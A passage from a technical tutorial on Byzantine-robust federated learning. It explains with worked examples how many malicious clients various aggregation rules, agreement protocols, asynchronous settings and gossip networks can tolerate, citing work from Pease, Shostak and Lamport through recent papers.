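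Without symmetry, the limit depends on the number of parameters, d. Some point always has a depth of at least n/(d + 1) among all n updates, so the median cannot be a distant point if f < n/(d + 1). With 100 clients and ten parameters, the median tolerates at least 9 malicious clients. The samples that Davies and Gather describe show that no affine-equivariant estimator can guarantee more in general. Cambus and colleagues give the same limit for outputs that must be weighted averages of honest updates. The reason is related, since every point with a depth above f is such an average.

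Symmetry also protects less if the attacker sees all 100 updates before choosing which clients to take over. The attacker can then pick f clients on the same side of a symmetric cloud, which may reduce the centre's depth to n/2 − f. The argument above then requires f < n/4, or at most 24 malicious clients.

### Spectral filters

Spectral filters are rules that find the direction in which the updates vary most. The server gives each update a weight, lowers the weights of those that lie far out in that direction, and repeats until no direction has unusually large variance. It then takes the weighted mean.

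Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients*, study the optimization problem behind such filters. The server looks for weights, each at most 1/(n − f), that minimize the largest variance in any direction. A search often ends at a stationary point, where no small change in the weights gives a first-order improvement. They prove that, for distributions with bounded covariance, every stationary point is close to the best solution if and only if the malicious share is below one third.

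A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose 66 honest clients send 0 and 34 malicious clients send 1. The server gives equal weight to all 34 malicious updates and 32 of the honest ones, and none to the rest. The weighted mean is 0.515, which is closer to 1 than to 0. Shifting a little weight from the malicious updates to the unused zeros would increase the variance, so the search stops there. The best solution would put all the weight on the 66 zeros and have no variance. If the attacker sends a million instead of 1, the error is a million times larger.

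With 33 malicious clients and 34 weighted zeros, the mean is 0.493. The zeros are now closer to the mean than the malicious values are, so shifting weight to the zeros lowers the variance and the search doesn't get stuck.

The "only if" part is an impossibility result, but it applies only to methods that might stop at any stationary point. A particular filter can avoid the bad stationary points. In the example with 34 malicious clients, if the filter starts with equal weights, the mean is 0.34. The malicious updates lie farther from that mean than the honest ones, so the filter lowers their weights first. For linear regression, Zhu and colleagues find stationary points arbitrarily far from the best solution, yet they construct efficient algorithms.

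Replacing the filter with a trimmed mean would raise the limit to 49, but it could greatly reduce accuracy. The trimmed mean's error bound depends on the variance summed over all coordinates, while the filter's depends on the variance in the single direction where it is largest. In a model with d parameters, the sum can be d times as large.

### Three checks for a quoted threshold

1. **Is there an impossibility proof?** Phrases such as "only if" or "no algorithm can" point to one. "If f < n/3, then training converges" does not.
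2. **Which methods and problems does it cover?** A counterexample to CGE limits CGE. The 1/(2 + B²) theorem covers every algorithm, but only when nothing beyond G and B restricts the honest losses.
3. **Does another rule work just above the threshold?** For a one-third condition, try 34 malicious clients out of 100. The other rule has to reach the same goal under the same assumptions, so a bounded aggregate is no substitute for the exact optimum.

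## Decide whether a trusted server exists: the one-third limit on agreement

Without a trusted server, clients have to exchange updates directly. If their messages are unsigned, they can be sure of agreeing only if fewer than a third of them are malicious (n > 3f), so at most 33 of 100 clients can be malicious. This limit doesn't depend on the gradients, the aggregation rule or differences in the clients' data.

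Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, proved the one-third limit for groups of computers that have to agree on values such as the time or a sensor reading. Every honest computer must end up with the same list of n values, one per computer. The list must contain the true value of each honest computer, but the entries for malicious computers can be anything. Clients that share such a list can apply the same aggregation rule to it and get the same model.

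Before Pease and colleagues published this result, people generally assumed that a system of three computers could tolerate a fault in one of them. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) retold the result as a story about generals who communicate by messenger, which gave Byzantine faults their name.

### Three clients cannot tolerate one liar

Suppose client C has to send a value, 0 or 1, to clients A and B. If C is honest, the other honest clients must accept C's value. If C is malicious, A and B may accept either value, but it must be the same one. A and B check on C by telling each other what they received.

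1. Suppose C is honest and sends 1 to both, but B is malicious and tells A that C sent 0. A must accept 1, because C is honest.
2. Now suppose C is malicious and sends 1 to A and 0 to B. B honestly tells A that C sent 0. A has received the same messages as in step 1, so A accepts 1 again.
3. B has the same problem. If C had honestly sent 0 to both and a malicious A had claimed to have received 1, B would have had to accept 0. B receives the same messages when C is malicious, so B accepts 0.
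4. When C is malicious, A therefore accepts 1 and B accepts 0, although both are honest.

A knows that either B or C is lying but can't tell which. Asking more questions doesn't help when the liar keeps answering as an honest client would if the other client were lying.

Lamport and colleagues warn readers not to trust informal arguments like this one, because equally plausible ones have "proved" false results. The rigorous proof by Pease and colleagues allows any number of rounds. Fischer, Lynch and Merritt later found a shorter one, which Roughgarden (2021), in *Foundations of Blockchains Lecture #3*, explains with six machines. Assume that some protocol works for three clients, and install it on six machines connected in a ring:

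C₀ – A – B – C₁ – A′ – B′ – back to C₀

C₀ has the value 0 and C₁ has the value 1. Each machine has one neighbour in each of the other two roles, so it runs as if it were in an ordinary group of three. For any two neighbours, a single malicious client could produce all the messages they receive from outside by running copies of the other four machines. The protocol's guarantees must therefore hold for every neighbouring pair:

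- A accepts 0, because its neighbour C₀ is an honest sender with the value 0.
- B accepts 1, because its neighbour C₁ is an honest sender with the value 1.
- A and B accept the same value, because they are two honest receivers.

These three statements contradict each other, so no such protocol exists. Roughgarden adds that letting the clients make random choices doesn't avoid the problem.

### From three clients to any number

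Suppose a protocol worked for 99 clients, 33 of them malicious. Three parties could then each run 33 of the clients. If one party were malicious, at most 33 of the simulated clients would be, so the protocol would still work and the three parties would agree. But three parties can't guarantee agreement when one of them is malicious, so the protocol for 99 clients can't exist either.

The same argument works whenever n is at most 3f, because the clients then fit into three groups of at most f. For 100 clients and f = 34, the groups have 34, 33 and 33 members. For f = 33, the argument fails because three groups of 33 hold only 99 clients. Pease and colleagues proved that a protocol exists whenever n is at least 3f + 1, which includes this case.

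Accepting small differences between the clients' results doesn't raise the limit. Lamport and colleagues show this for generals who must attack within ten minutes of one another, and within ten minutes of the time ordered if the commander is loyal. If three generals could do that, they could also agree exactly. The commander would order 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who got a time of 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one who got 1:50 or later would retreat. A lieutenant with a time in between would copy the other's decision, or retreat if the other was also undecided. Two loyal lieutenants' times differ by at most ten minutes, so they could never make opposite decisions.

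This rules out a single broadcast that is only approximately consistent. Averaging agreement, in which clients bring their models closer together, has different requirements.

### How four clients do it

With four clients, one of them malicious, two rounds of messages are enough for the honest clients to agree. Suppose the three honest clients hold 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. The malicious client sends −509 to the first, 1.0 to the second and 509 to the third. If each honest client took the median of its four numbers after the first round, they would get different results of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1.

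The honest clients instead first tell one another what they received. Each honest client then has three reports of the malicious client's number: −509, 1.0 and 509. All three honest clients record the median of these reports, 1.0, and their final median is also 1.0.

The malicious client can also lie about what others sent, for example by telling the second client that the first one's number was 509. The second client still receives 0.8 directly from the first client and again from the third, so the median of the three reports is 0.8. With only three clients in total, the second client would have just two reports, 0.8 and 509, and no majority.

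Tolerating more malicious clients requires relaying more messages. Lamport and colleagues' protocol for unsigned messages needs f + 1 rounds and up to (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − f − 1) messages for each value. With 100 clients and f = 33, that is 34 rounds and about 10⁶⁵ messages. Combining messages reduces this number, and later protocols need far fewer. *Byzantine consensus is Θ(n²)* (Civit, Dzulfikar and colleagues, 2023) shows that deterministic protocols with f < n/3 need a number of words proportional to n² in the worst case, and that this number is sufficient, where a word holds a fixed number of values and signatures. For 100 clients, n² is 10,000.

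### What a trusted server changes

The limit in these examples comes from equivocation. C can make A and B disagree only by telling them different things, and B can frame C only because A didn't see what C sent to B.

A trusted server removes this possibility because it sends all clients the same aggregate. Agreement is then automatic for any number of malicious clients, and the remaining limit comes from the aggregation rule, which can tolerate up to 49 malicious clients out of 100.

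A shared channel can't always replace a trusted server. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty device can put a borderline signal on a wire, which some computers read as 0 and others as 1.

If fewer than a third of clients are malicious and messages arrive on time, the clients can replace the server themselves. They need a Byzantine broadcast protocol, which ensures that all honest clients accept the same value from each sender. One training round then works like this:

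1. Every honest client starts from the same model and computes its update.
2. Each client sends its update to the others through the broadcast protocol.
3. All honest clients now have the same list of n updates, and each applies the same aggregation rule to it.
4. Each moves its model by the resulting aggregate, so all honest clients still have the same model.

Gupta and Vaidya, as well as Liu and colleagues, use this to extend results for a trusted server to networks without one. The method works for any server algorithm, but if the algorithm makes random choices, such as the shuffle in bucketing, the clients must all use the same random numbers.

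Without a trusted server, the number of malicious clients must stay within both the broadcast limit and the aggregation rule's limit. With 100 clients and unsigned messages, the trimmed mean's limit falls from 49 to 33, while Bulyan's stays at 24. If the clients' data differ with B = 1, the trimmed mean's limit is already 33 with a server, so removing the server doesn't lower it. The two limits happen to be equal, but one comes from differences in data and the other from equivocation.

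### What signatures change

A digital signature lets anyone check who wrote a message and whether somebody altered it. If C sends a signed 1 to A and a signed 0 to B, A and B can compare the messages and prove that C lied. B can no longer frame an honest C, because B can't forge C's signature on a 0.

For networks with a known limit on message delay, Lamport and colleagues give a protocol that tolerates any number of malicious clients:

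1. The sender signs a value and sends it to everyone.
2. A client that receives a correctly signed value for the first time adds its own signature and passes it on to everyone who hasn't signed it.
3. After f + 1 rounds, each client looks at all the values it has received with the sender's signature. If there is exactly one, it accepts that value. Otherwise, it uses a default that everyone knows in advance.

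If the sender is honest, nobody can forge another value. A malicious sender might send a new value to one honest client in the last round, too late for that client to pass it on. But such a value needs f + 1 signatures, at least one of which must come from an honest client who has already passed the value on to everyone else.

Signatures also invalidate the argument with six machines. To deceive A and B, a malicious C would have to run copies of the other four machines, including A′ and B′. But A′ and B′ would have to sign messages with the secret keys of A and B, which C doesn't have. Roughgarden stresses that every client must know the others' public keys from the start, so a federated system would have to distribute these keys before training.

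"Any number" applies to broadcasting one sender's value. The limit is lower if every client starts with its own value and they must agree on one, choosing the honest clients' value whenever all honest clients start with the same one. Suppose 50 clients start with 0 and 50 start with 1, and all follow the protocol. The clients with 0 must choose 0, because the other 50 might be malicious. Those with 1 must choose 1 for the same reason, so the two groups disagree. Signatures don't help because nobody forges anything or sends different values to different clients. This kind of agreement therefore needs an honest majority, so at most 49 of 100 clients can be malicious.

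Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988) make the same distinction in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*. They list agreement with signed messages in synchronous networks as possible with any number of faults, but note that meeting the stricter condition on starting values then requires a distinguished sender to have signed those values.

Clients that simulate a server only need to broadcast their updates. In a synchronous network, signatures let the honest clients among 100 end up with the same list of updates even if 80 clients are malicious. But no aggregation rule works without an honest majority, so signatures raise the limit from 33 malicious clients to only 49.

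### Silence leads to the same limit

So far we have assumed that every message arrives on time, so a client that sends nothing must be faulty. In an asynchronous network, delays have no known limit, so the recipient can't tell a slow client from a silent one. The one-third limit arises in this setting for a different reason.

A recipient that waits for all n messages may wait forever, because the f malicious clients may never send theirs. It therefore has to continue after n − f messages. But the f missing messages may be from honest clients that are merely slow, in which case the replies come from all f malicious clients and only n − 2f honest ones. The honest replies outnumber the malicious ones only if n − 2f > f, or n > 3f. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) uses this argument to explain how many copies of a server its protocol needs.

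| Clients (n) | Malicious (f) | Messages to wait for (n − f) | Honest ones, at least (n − 2f) | Honest majority? |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | No |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| 99 | 32 | 67 | 35 | Yes |
| 99 | 33 | 66 | 33 | No |
| 100 | 33 | 67 | 34 | Yes |
| 100 | 34 | 66 | 32 | No |

A trusted server has the same problem if it can't wait for late clients. Suppose it has 99 clients, 33 of them malicious, and it receives 0 from 33 clients and 10 from another 33, while the remaining 33 are late. If the clients that sent 10 are malicious and the late ones hold 0, the honest mean is 0. If the clients that sent 0 are malicious and the late ones hold 10, the honest mean is 10. The server receives the same values in both cases, so no aggregation rule can be close to both means. Signatures wouldn't help, because the server already knows who sent each value.

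Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2022), in *Impact of redundancy in resilient distributed optimization and learning*, separate the two kinds of failure. Their trusted server continues once it has received n − r gradients, where r is the largest number of clients that may be late. Up to f of these gradients may be false, so an honest majority requires n − r > 2f, or n > 2f + r. With 100 clients:

| Late clients allowed (r) | Largest f |
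|---:|---:|
| 0 | 49 |
| 10 | 44 |
| 20 | 39 |
| 33 | 33 |

If every malicious client may stay silent, r must be at least f, and setting r = f gives n > 3f. If honest clients also drop out, r can be higher.

Late clients reduce accuracy even when f is below the one-third limit. For 100 clients and f = 33, the trimmed mean has a κ of 0.97 if everyone replies. If the server uses only 67 updates and 33 of them are false, κ rises to 33/(67 − 66) = 33, even when the error is measured only against the honest clients who replied. Finding the exact optimum for all the honest clients also requires more redundancy when some clients are late. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, with r late clients, any n − r − 2f honest clients must have the same best model as the whole honest group. With f = r = 33, every honest client must have that same best model on its own, whereas if nobody is late, the requirement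 applies only to groups of 34.

Differences in data can lower the limit too. Suppose the same 100 − f clients reply in every round, and the honest ones among them differ with B = 1. The one-third limit then applies to the clients who reply, so f must be less than (100 − f)/3, which allows only 24 malicious clients.

### Deadlines and delayed messages

A server can limit its wait by setting a deadline, but the higher limit applies again only if honest clients reliably meet that deadline. If it is too short, the server treats slow honest clients as missing, and an attacker can cause the same problem by delaying them. With 100 clients and 40 malicious ones, delaying 21 honest clients past the deadline leaves 40 false updates and 39 honest ones. Castro and Liskov note that delaying an honest machine is generally easier than taking control of it.

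Dwork and colleagues proved that agreement without a server requires n > 3f in partially synchronous networks, even with signatures. These networks fall between the synchronous and asynchronous extremes because message delay has a limit, but the limit is either unknown or holds only after some unknown time.

The proof divides 99 clients into three groups of 33. The first group is honest and starts with 0, the second is honest and starts with 1, and the third is malicious. The network delays all messages between the two honest groups. The malicious clients act towards the first group as if they had started with 0, and towards the second as if they had started with 1. The second group appears to the first to have crashed, so the first eventually has to decide without it and chooses 0. The second group chooses 1 in the same way. The malicious clients may have signed contradictory messages, but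 the honest groups can't compare them until after they have decided.

Decentralized Thoughts' *On the impossibility of Byzantine agreement for n=3f in partial synchrony* (2019) points out that this proof relies on both equivocation and delay. If faulty clients can only crash, or if messages arrive within a known time and clients can sign them, protocols can tolerate any minority of faulty clients. The trusted server's limit relies only on false values and delay, so it holds even without equivocation.

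The next table gives the largest number of malicious clients out of 100 for agreement on the clients' own values, without a server:

| Message delay | Unsigned messages | Signed messages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Known limit | 33 | 49 |
| Partially synchronous | 33 | 33 |
| No limit at all | 0 | 0 |

The zeros apply to deterministic protocols. When message delays have no limit, these protocols can't guarantee a decision if even one participant may crash. A trusted server avoids this problem because it decides alone.

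A designer who expects messages to arrive on time but isn't sure can use a protocol that covers both cases. *Synchronous Consensus with Optimal Asynchronous Fallback Guarantees* (2019) shows that a signed protocol can tolerate *s* malicious participants in a synchronous network and *a* malicious participants in an asynchronous one if and only if *a* + 2*s* < *n*, where *n* is the total number of participants. With 100 clients, a protocol that tolerates 49 malicious clients in a synchronous network can tolerate only 1 in an asynchronous one. If the synchronous limit is 40, the asynchronous limit rises to 19, and if it is 34, the asynchronous limit rises to 31.

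### Replicated servers and blockchain committees

A federated system can also spread the server's work over several computers, called replicas, so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. The one-third limit then applies to the replicas. Castro and Liskov's protocol needs 3f + 1 replicas to tolerate f malicious ones, so it needs four to tolerate one and seven to tolerate two. A fifth or sixth replica would add messages without letting the system tolerate a second malicious one.

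Applied to federated learning, the protocol would work roughly as follows:

1. A client sends its update to the replica currently in charge, which forwards it to the others.
2. The replicas exchange signed messages to fix the order in which they process the updates. An honest replica goes ahead only when 2f + 1 replicas, possibly including itself, have confirmed the same order.
3. Each replica runs the aggregation rule and sends the result to the clients.
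4. A client accepts a result once f + 1 replicas have sent the same one, because at least one of them must be honest.

With four replicas, any two groups of three have at least two members in common, and at least one of these is honest. An honest replica doesn't confirm two different orders, so the groups can't settle on different ones. The replicas must also start from the same model and compute identical results. They should add the updates in the same order, since rounding could otherwise make their results differ slightly.

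Clients who only send updates don't count towards this limit. Castro and Liskov's protocol keeps honest replicas consistent however many clients are malicious, but it doesn't stop an authorised client from submitting garbage. If the replicas use the plain average, a single malicious client can choose the result, and all honest replicas will agree on it. A system with 100 clients, four replicas and the trimmed mean can tolerate 49 malicious clients and one malicious replica at the same time. If the replicas can't wait for late clients, the limit on clients falls to 33, and adding replicas won't raise it.

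The limit on replicas also assumes that they fail independently. One attack may compromise all four copies of the same software under one administrator, so Castro and Liskov recommend different implementations, operating systems, passwords and administrators. In their file system test, replication slowed the service by only 3%. But the protocol doesn't protect privacy, so a single malicious replica can leak every update it sees.

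A blockchain can take the server's place in a similar way, with a committee that agrees on which updates or models to record. If the committee uses a partially synchronous agreement protocol, the one-third limit applies to its members. A committee of ten tolerates three malicious members. Four could prevent agreement or lead honest members to different decisions, even if the other 96 clients in a system of 100 were honest.

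Committee members who also train on their own data count towards both the committee limit and the client limit. If 33 of the 100 clients are malicious and the system picks ten at random for the committee, an average of 3.3 members will be malicious, which is more than the committee can tolerate.

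## Bound training that has no central server

Clients can train together without holding exactly the same model, as long as their models stay close to one another and end up near a good one. This weaker goal matters most when message delays have no known limit, because deterministic protocols for exact agreement then tolerate no malicious clients, while protocols for approximate agreement can tolerate 33 out of 100.

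### Averaging agreement

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*, reduce training without a server to a simpler problem, which they call averaging agreement. Each honest client starts with a vector, exchanges messages with the others and ends with a new vector. Let Δ be the largest distance between the starting vectors of any two honest clients. A deterministic protocol solves the problem with constant C if it meets two conditions for every whole number N:

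- The final honest vectors are within Δ/2ᴺ of one another.
- The mean of the final honest vectors is within CΔ of the mean of the starting ones.

If the honest clients start with numbers between 0 and 1, choosing N = 10 brings their numbers within 0.001 of one another. A larger N brings the numbers closer together but requires more messages. Even then, their common value may remain up to C away from the honest mean.

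### Why averaging is as hard as learning

The corresponding goal for training is that the honest clients' final models lie within a chosen distance δ of one another, and that the gradient of the honest clients' average loss, evaluated at the average of these models, has norm at most about CK, where K is the largest difference between two honest clients' gradients at the same model. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that a protocol for averaging agreement can be converted into a training algorithm with the same C, and a training algorithm into a protocol with almost the same C.

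To train with an averaging protocol, the clients start from the same model and repeat these steps:

1. Each client computes a gradient at its own model, using larger batches of data as training goes on.
2. The clients run the averaging protocol on their gradients. In round t, they choose N so that the differences between the gradients shrink by a factor of at least t.
3. Each client takes a step along its resulting gradient.
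4. The clients run the protocol again with N = 1, this time on their models.

At the end, the clients use a shared random seed to pick one of the rounds and return their models from that round. Without step 4, the clients' models would drift apart as the small differences left between their gradients added up. Once the models are close and the batches are large, the protocol shifts the mean gradient by at most about CK, so the loss keeps falling as long as the true gradient is longer than CK. The number of rounds in the proof grows with 1/δ³, so halving δ takes about eight times as many rounds.

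In the other direction, a training algorithm can be used to average the vectors x₁, x₂ and so on. Each honest client i uses the loss ½‖θ − xᵢ‖², whose gradient at a model θ is θ − xᵢ. Any two of these gradients differ by the distance between the clients' vectors, so K equals Δ. The average gradient is θ minus the mean of the vectors, so a model with a small average gradient is close to that mean. Training therefore solves the averaging problem, and anything impossible for averaging is also impossible for training.

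The guarantee is useful only if K is finite. This condition excludes the curved and flat clients described earlier, whose gradients differ more and more as the model moves away from the optimum.

### Minimum-diameter averaging

El-Mhamdi and colleagues give two protocols. In minimum-diameter averaging, each client repeats the following:

1. Send the current vector to everyone and wait for n − f vectors.
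2. Among these, find the n − 2f vectors with the smallest diameter, meaning the smallest largest distance between any two of them.
3. Take their average as the new vector.

The clients don't need a broadcast protocol, so a malicious client can send a different message to each of the others. Without one, the method requires n ≥ 6f + 1, where n is the total number of clients and f is the number of malicious ones, so it tolerates at most 16 malicious clients out of 100.

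The condition n > 6f comes from comparing the selections of two honest clients. Each selects n − 2f vectors, whose diameter is at most Δ because n − 2f honest vectors were available. Up to f vectors in each selection may be malicious. If the two selections share an honest vector, every malicious vector in them is within Δ of it, so a malicious vector in one selection is at most 2Δ from one in the other. This contributes at most 2fΔ to the difference between the sums. Each client may also have missed or dropped 2f honest vectors, which contributes up to another 2fΔ. The averages therefore differ by at most 4fΔ/(n − 2f), which is less than Δ only if n > 6f. With 100 clients, each repetition at least halves the diameter if f = 10, but may reduce it by only 6% if f = 16.

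An example with six clients, one of them malicious, shows that this method really is subject to the limit. Two honest clients hold −1, one holds 0 and two hold 1. The malicious client sends −1.99 to the clients at −1 and delays one of the 1s on its way to them, so they receive −1.99, −1, −1, 0 and 1. Dropping the 1 leaves a diameter of 1.99, whereas dropping the −1.99 would leave 2, so they keep the false value and average to −0.9975. Similarly, the malicious client sends 1.99 to the clients at 1 and delays one of the −1s, so they average to 0.9975. The two groups barely move toward each other, and the malicious client can slow them further by sending numbers even closer to −2 and 2.

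Finding the tightest group is also slow. With f = 10, a client that checked every possible group would compare about 6 × 10¹² of them. A faster version drops the f vectors farthest from the client's own and averages the rest, but it needs n ≥ 7f + 1, so it tolerates at most 14 malicious clients.

### Reliable broadcast with the trimmed mean

The other protocol tolerates 33 malicious clients out of 100 by using reliable broadcast, under which honest clients never accept different vectors from the same sender. Clients confirm to one another what they have received and accept a vector only after enough confirmations. Any two groups of 67 clients share at least 34 members, at least one of whom is honest and confirms only one version.

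Clients may still receive different vectors, because some vectors arrive late. Each client therefore reports which vectors it has, and waits until it has every vector listed by n − f clients. Any two honest clients then have at least n − f vectors in common. Each takes the trimmed mean of its vectors, and the procedure repeats.

In each coordinate, at least n − 3f of the values that survive trimming are the same for both clients, and at most f differ. One repetition therefore multiplies the range of the honest values by at most f/(n − 2f), which is less than 1 if n > 3f. The range shrinks slowly when f is near n/3. With f = 33, the factor is 33/34, and the formula in the proof gives 119 repetitions to halve the diameter, compared with five for f = 10.

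### How far the average can move

No protocol can keep C below 2f/(n − f) when messages may be late. Suppose that 10 of 100 clients are malicious, 70 honest clients hold 0 and 20 hold 1. The malicious clients send 0, and the network delays ten of the 1s. A client that holds 0 then sees 80 zeros and ten 1s. Those ten 1s could have come from the malicious clients, in which case all honest clients might have started at 0 and Δ would be zero. The client must therefore return exactly 0, and the others must end up close to it. The honest mean is 20/90, or about 0.22, so returning 0 gives an error of 0.22. Half of this error comes from leaving out the ten honest clients whose messages are late, and half from ignoring the ten whose 1s arrived but could be malicious.

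Minimum-diameter averaging comes within a factor of about 1.5 of this limit when malicious clients are rare. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove a constant of 4f/√h for the trimmed mean, where h = n − f is the number of honest clients. This is larger than the constant for minimum-diameter averaging by a factor of order √h.

Much of this gap arises because the proof bounds the honest range in each coordinate separately and then adds up the coordinates. Using the variance instead gives a smaller constant. In each coordinate, a client's first trimmed mean is at least the mean of the n − 3f lowest honest values. The squared distance from this lower limit to the honest mean is at most 2f/(n − 3f) times the honest variance, by the same calculation that gave the trimmed mean's κ. The same bound holds for the upper limit, the mean of the n − 3f highest honest values, and later repetitions stay between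 the two limits. Since the total honest variance is at most Δ²/2, C is at most √(f/(n − 3f)).

| Malicious clients out of 100 | Lower limit for all protocols | Minimum-diameter averaging | Trimmed mean, published bound | Trimmed mean, variance bound |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 2.05 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 4.22 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.38 | 10.5 | 6.98 | 0.55 |
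| 33 | 0.99 | no guarantee | 16.1 | 5.74 |

On these figures, minimum-diameter averaging has the better guarantee only for up to six malicious clients.

With very few attackers, the trimmed mean really is less accurate than minimum-diameter averaging. Suppose each of 99 honest clients holds a vector with a 1 in its own coordinate and zeros elsewhere, and one malicious client sends only zeros. Trimming removes the single 1 from every coordinate, so the trimmed mean is zero. The honest mean has length 0.10 and the honest vectors have diameter 1.41, so C is at least 0.07, more than twice the value guaranteed for minimum-diameter averaging.

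### Why a third of the clients is too many

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also prove that averaging agreement is impossible for n ≤ 3f if messages can be delayed without limit. As in the proof for partially synchronous networks, they delay all messages between two honest groups of at most f clients each.

Suppose 33 of 99 clients are malicious. They send 0 to the group that holds 0, and 1 to the group that holds 1. The first group receives 66 zeros and nothing from the remaining 33 clients. Those 33 could be malicious, in which case all honest clients started at 0, so the first group must return exactly 0. The second group must return 1 for the same reason, so the two groups never get closer.

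This limit also applies to training, so an asynchronous system of 100 clients can guarantee the training goal against at most 33 malicious ones, even though the clients no longer have to agree exactly.

### The cost in speed

El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured training speed with ten clients and f = 1. In their baseline, which also had no server, clients averaged all the updates. For large image classifiers, minimum-diameter averaging slowed training by a factor of at most 1.7 when all clients' data came from the same distribution. When the data differed, the slowdown almost tripled. Reliable broadcast with the trimmed mean slowed training by slightly more than a factor of ten, and that slowdown doubled when the data differed.

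Training is faster when clients have similar data, because they can skip the agreement on gradients and only bring their models together once per round. Small models slowed down more than big ones because their baseline runs had left much of the network's capacity unused. The code was not optimised, and the experiments focused on speed rather than resistance to attacks.

### What changes when messages arrive on time

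El-Mhamdi and colleagues state that if every message arrives on time, minimum-diameter averaging needs only n ≥ 4f + 1 and the trimmed mean only n ≥ 2f + 1. With 100 clients, minimum-diameter averaging would then tolerate up to 24 malicious ones and the trimmed mean up to 49.

The limit of 49 holds only if reliable broadcast still works when almost half of the clients are malicious. Like exact agreement, such broadcast requires signatures or a channel that delivers the same message to everyone. With unsigned messages, the limit remains 33. Minimum-diameter averaging doesn't use broadcast, so its limit of 24 holds without signatures.

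When fewer than one third of the clients are malicious, the trimmed mean doesn't need broadcast either, as long as every client can reach every other on time. Each client receives all n − f honest values and at most f false ones, which may differ from client to client. In each coordinate, the client's trimmed mean lies between the mean of the n − 2f lowest honest values and the mean of the n − 2f highest. For n > 3f, these two means differ by at most f/(n − 2f) times the honest range, so repeating the procedure brings the clients' values closer together. No client's value can later leave the interval between the two means, so the squared error is at most f/(n − 2f) times the honest variance, the same worst-case κ as with a trusted server.

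The method fails when exactly one third of the clients are malicious. Suppose A holds 0, B holds 1, and a malicious client C sends 0 to A and 1 to B in every round. A's median is then always 0 and B's is always 1, so the two never agree.

### Requiring a weighted average of honest vectors

Older work on approximate agreement requires the result to lie in the convex hull of the honest vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages, and not just close to their mean. This stricter requirement makes the limit depend on the number of parameters, d.

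If there are two parameters and 99 clients, with 33 clients at each corner of a triangle, any one of the three groups might be malicious. The result must therefore lie on the side opposite each corner, but no point lies on all three sides. With d parameters, the same argument uses d + 1 groups of f clients, which explains the earlier limit of f < n/(d + 1) for a trusted server. If f clients may be late, only n − f vectors are available, and the condition becomes n > (d + 2)f, which is the familiar n > 3f for one parameter. With 100 clients, this condition allows 24 malicious ones for two parameters and none for 98 or more. Averaging agreement avoids this limit because its result may lie slightly outside the hull of the honest vectors.

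The requirement can also make the result less accurate. Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025) compare four requirements in *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, assuming a trusted server and fewer than a third of clients malicious. They average every group of n − f vectors, since any of these averages could be the honest one, and find the smallest ball that contains them all. They then divide the distance between the server's output and the true honest average by the radius of this ball. A ratio of 1 is the best that any rule can guarantee.

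| Requirement | Does it bound the ratio by itself? | Ratio that a suitable rule can guarantee |
|---|---|---:|
| If all clients are honest and send the same vector, return it | No | 1 |
| If all honest clients send the same vector, return it | No | 2 |
| Stay within the honest range in every coordinate | Yes | 2√min(n, d) |
| Stay in the convex hull of the honest vectors | No | about 2d |

As an example of the last row, suppose 50 of 100 clients send (0, 0), 25 send (1, 0.01) and 25 send (1, −0.01), and the server must allow for any 25 being malicious. If the clients at (1, 0.01) are malicious, the output must lie on the line segment from (0, 0) to (1, −0.01). If the clients at (1, −0.01) are malicious, it must lie on the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0.01). The server must therefore return (0, 0), the only point on both segments. But if the 25 malicious clients are among those that sent (0,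 0), the honest mean is (0.67, 0). The trimmed mean would return (0.5, 0), which is much closer to the honest mean.

But a good ratio doesn't guarantee fast training. In a test on MNIST with ten clients and no attack, the rule with a ratio of 1 took 40,000 rounds to reach 77% accuracy. Minimum-diameter averaging, whose ratio is 2, needed far fewer rounds. Cambus and colleagues add that a broadcast protocol extends their results to synchronous networks without a server.

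Sometimes a limit depends on the number of parameters only because of the proof. In *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Peer-to-Peer Distributed Gradient-Descent*, Gupta and Vaidya (2021) have each client average its own model with a trimmed mean of the others', then update the result using the sum of the gradients that CGE keeps. They prove exact recovery under 2f-redundancy if f/n < 1/(1 + 2√d·L/μ). With 100 clients and L = μ, this allows 33 malicious clients for one parameter but only 4 for 100 parameters. Simulating a server that runs CGE would allow 33 for any number of parameters.

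### Networks where clients hear only their neighbours

So far, every client could message every other. In large systems, clients often exchange models with only a few neighbours, so an attacker's influence depends on its position in the network.

The usual method for such networks is gossip. In each round, client i replaces its vector xᵢ with

xᵢ − η Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ),

where the sum runs over its neighbours, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link and η is a step size. Each client moves a little towards its neighbours, and without attackers all of them converge to the average of the starting vectors.

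How fast they do so depends on the network's algebraic connectivity. For any set of numbers held by the clients that are not all equal, we can divide the weighted sum of squared differences across all links by the sum of the clients' squared distances from their mean. The algebraic connectivity is the smallest value this ratio can take. It is zero if the network splits into two unconnected parts, because all clients in one part can hold 0 and all clients in the other can hold 1 without any difference across a link. In a complete network, where every pair of clients is linked with weight 1, it equals the number of clients. Each round of gossip reduces the sum of squared distances from the mean by at least a fraction equal to η times the connectivity.

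In *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025) use this quantity to bound the number of attackers. They measure the connectivity of the honest clients after removing the malicious ones and their links. They assume that the malicious neighbours of any honest client have a total weight of at most b. If all weights are 1, an honest client can have at most b malicious neighbours.

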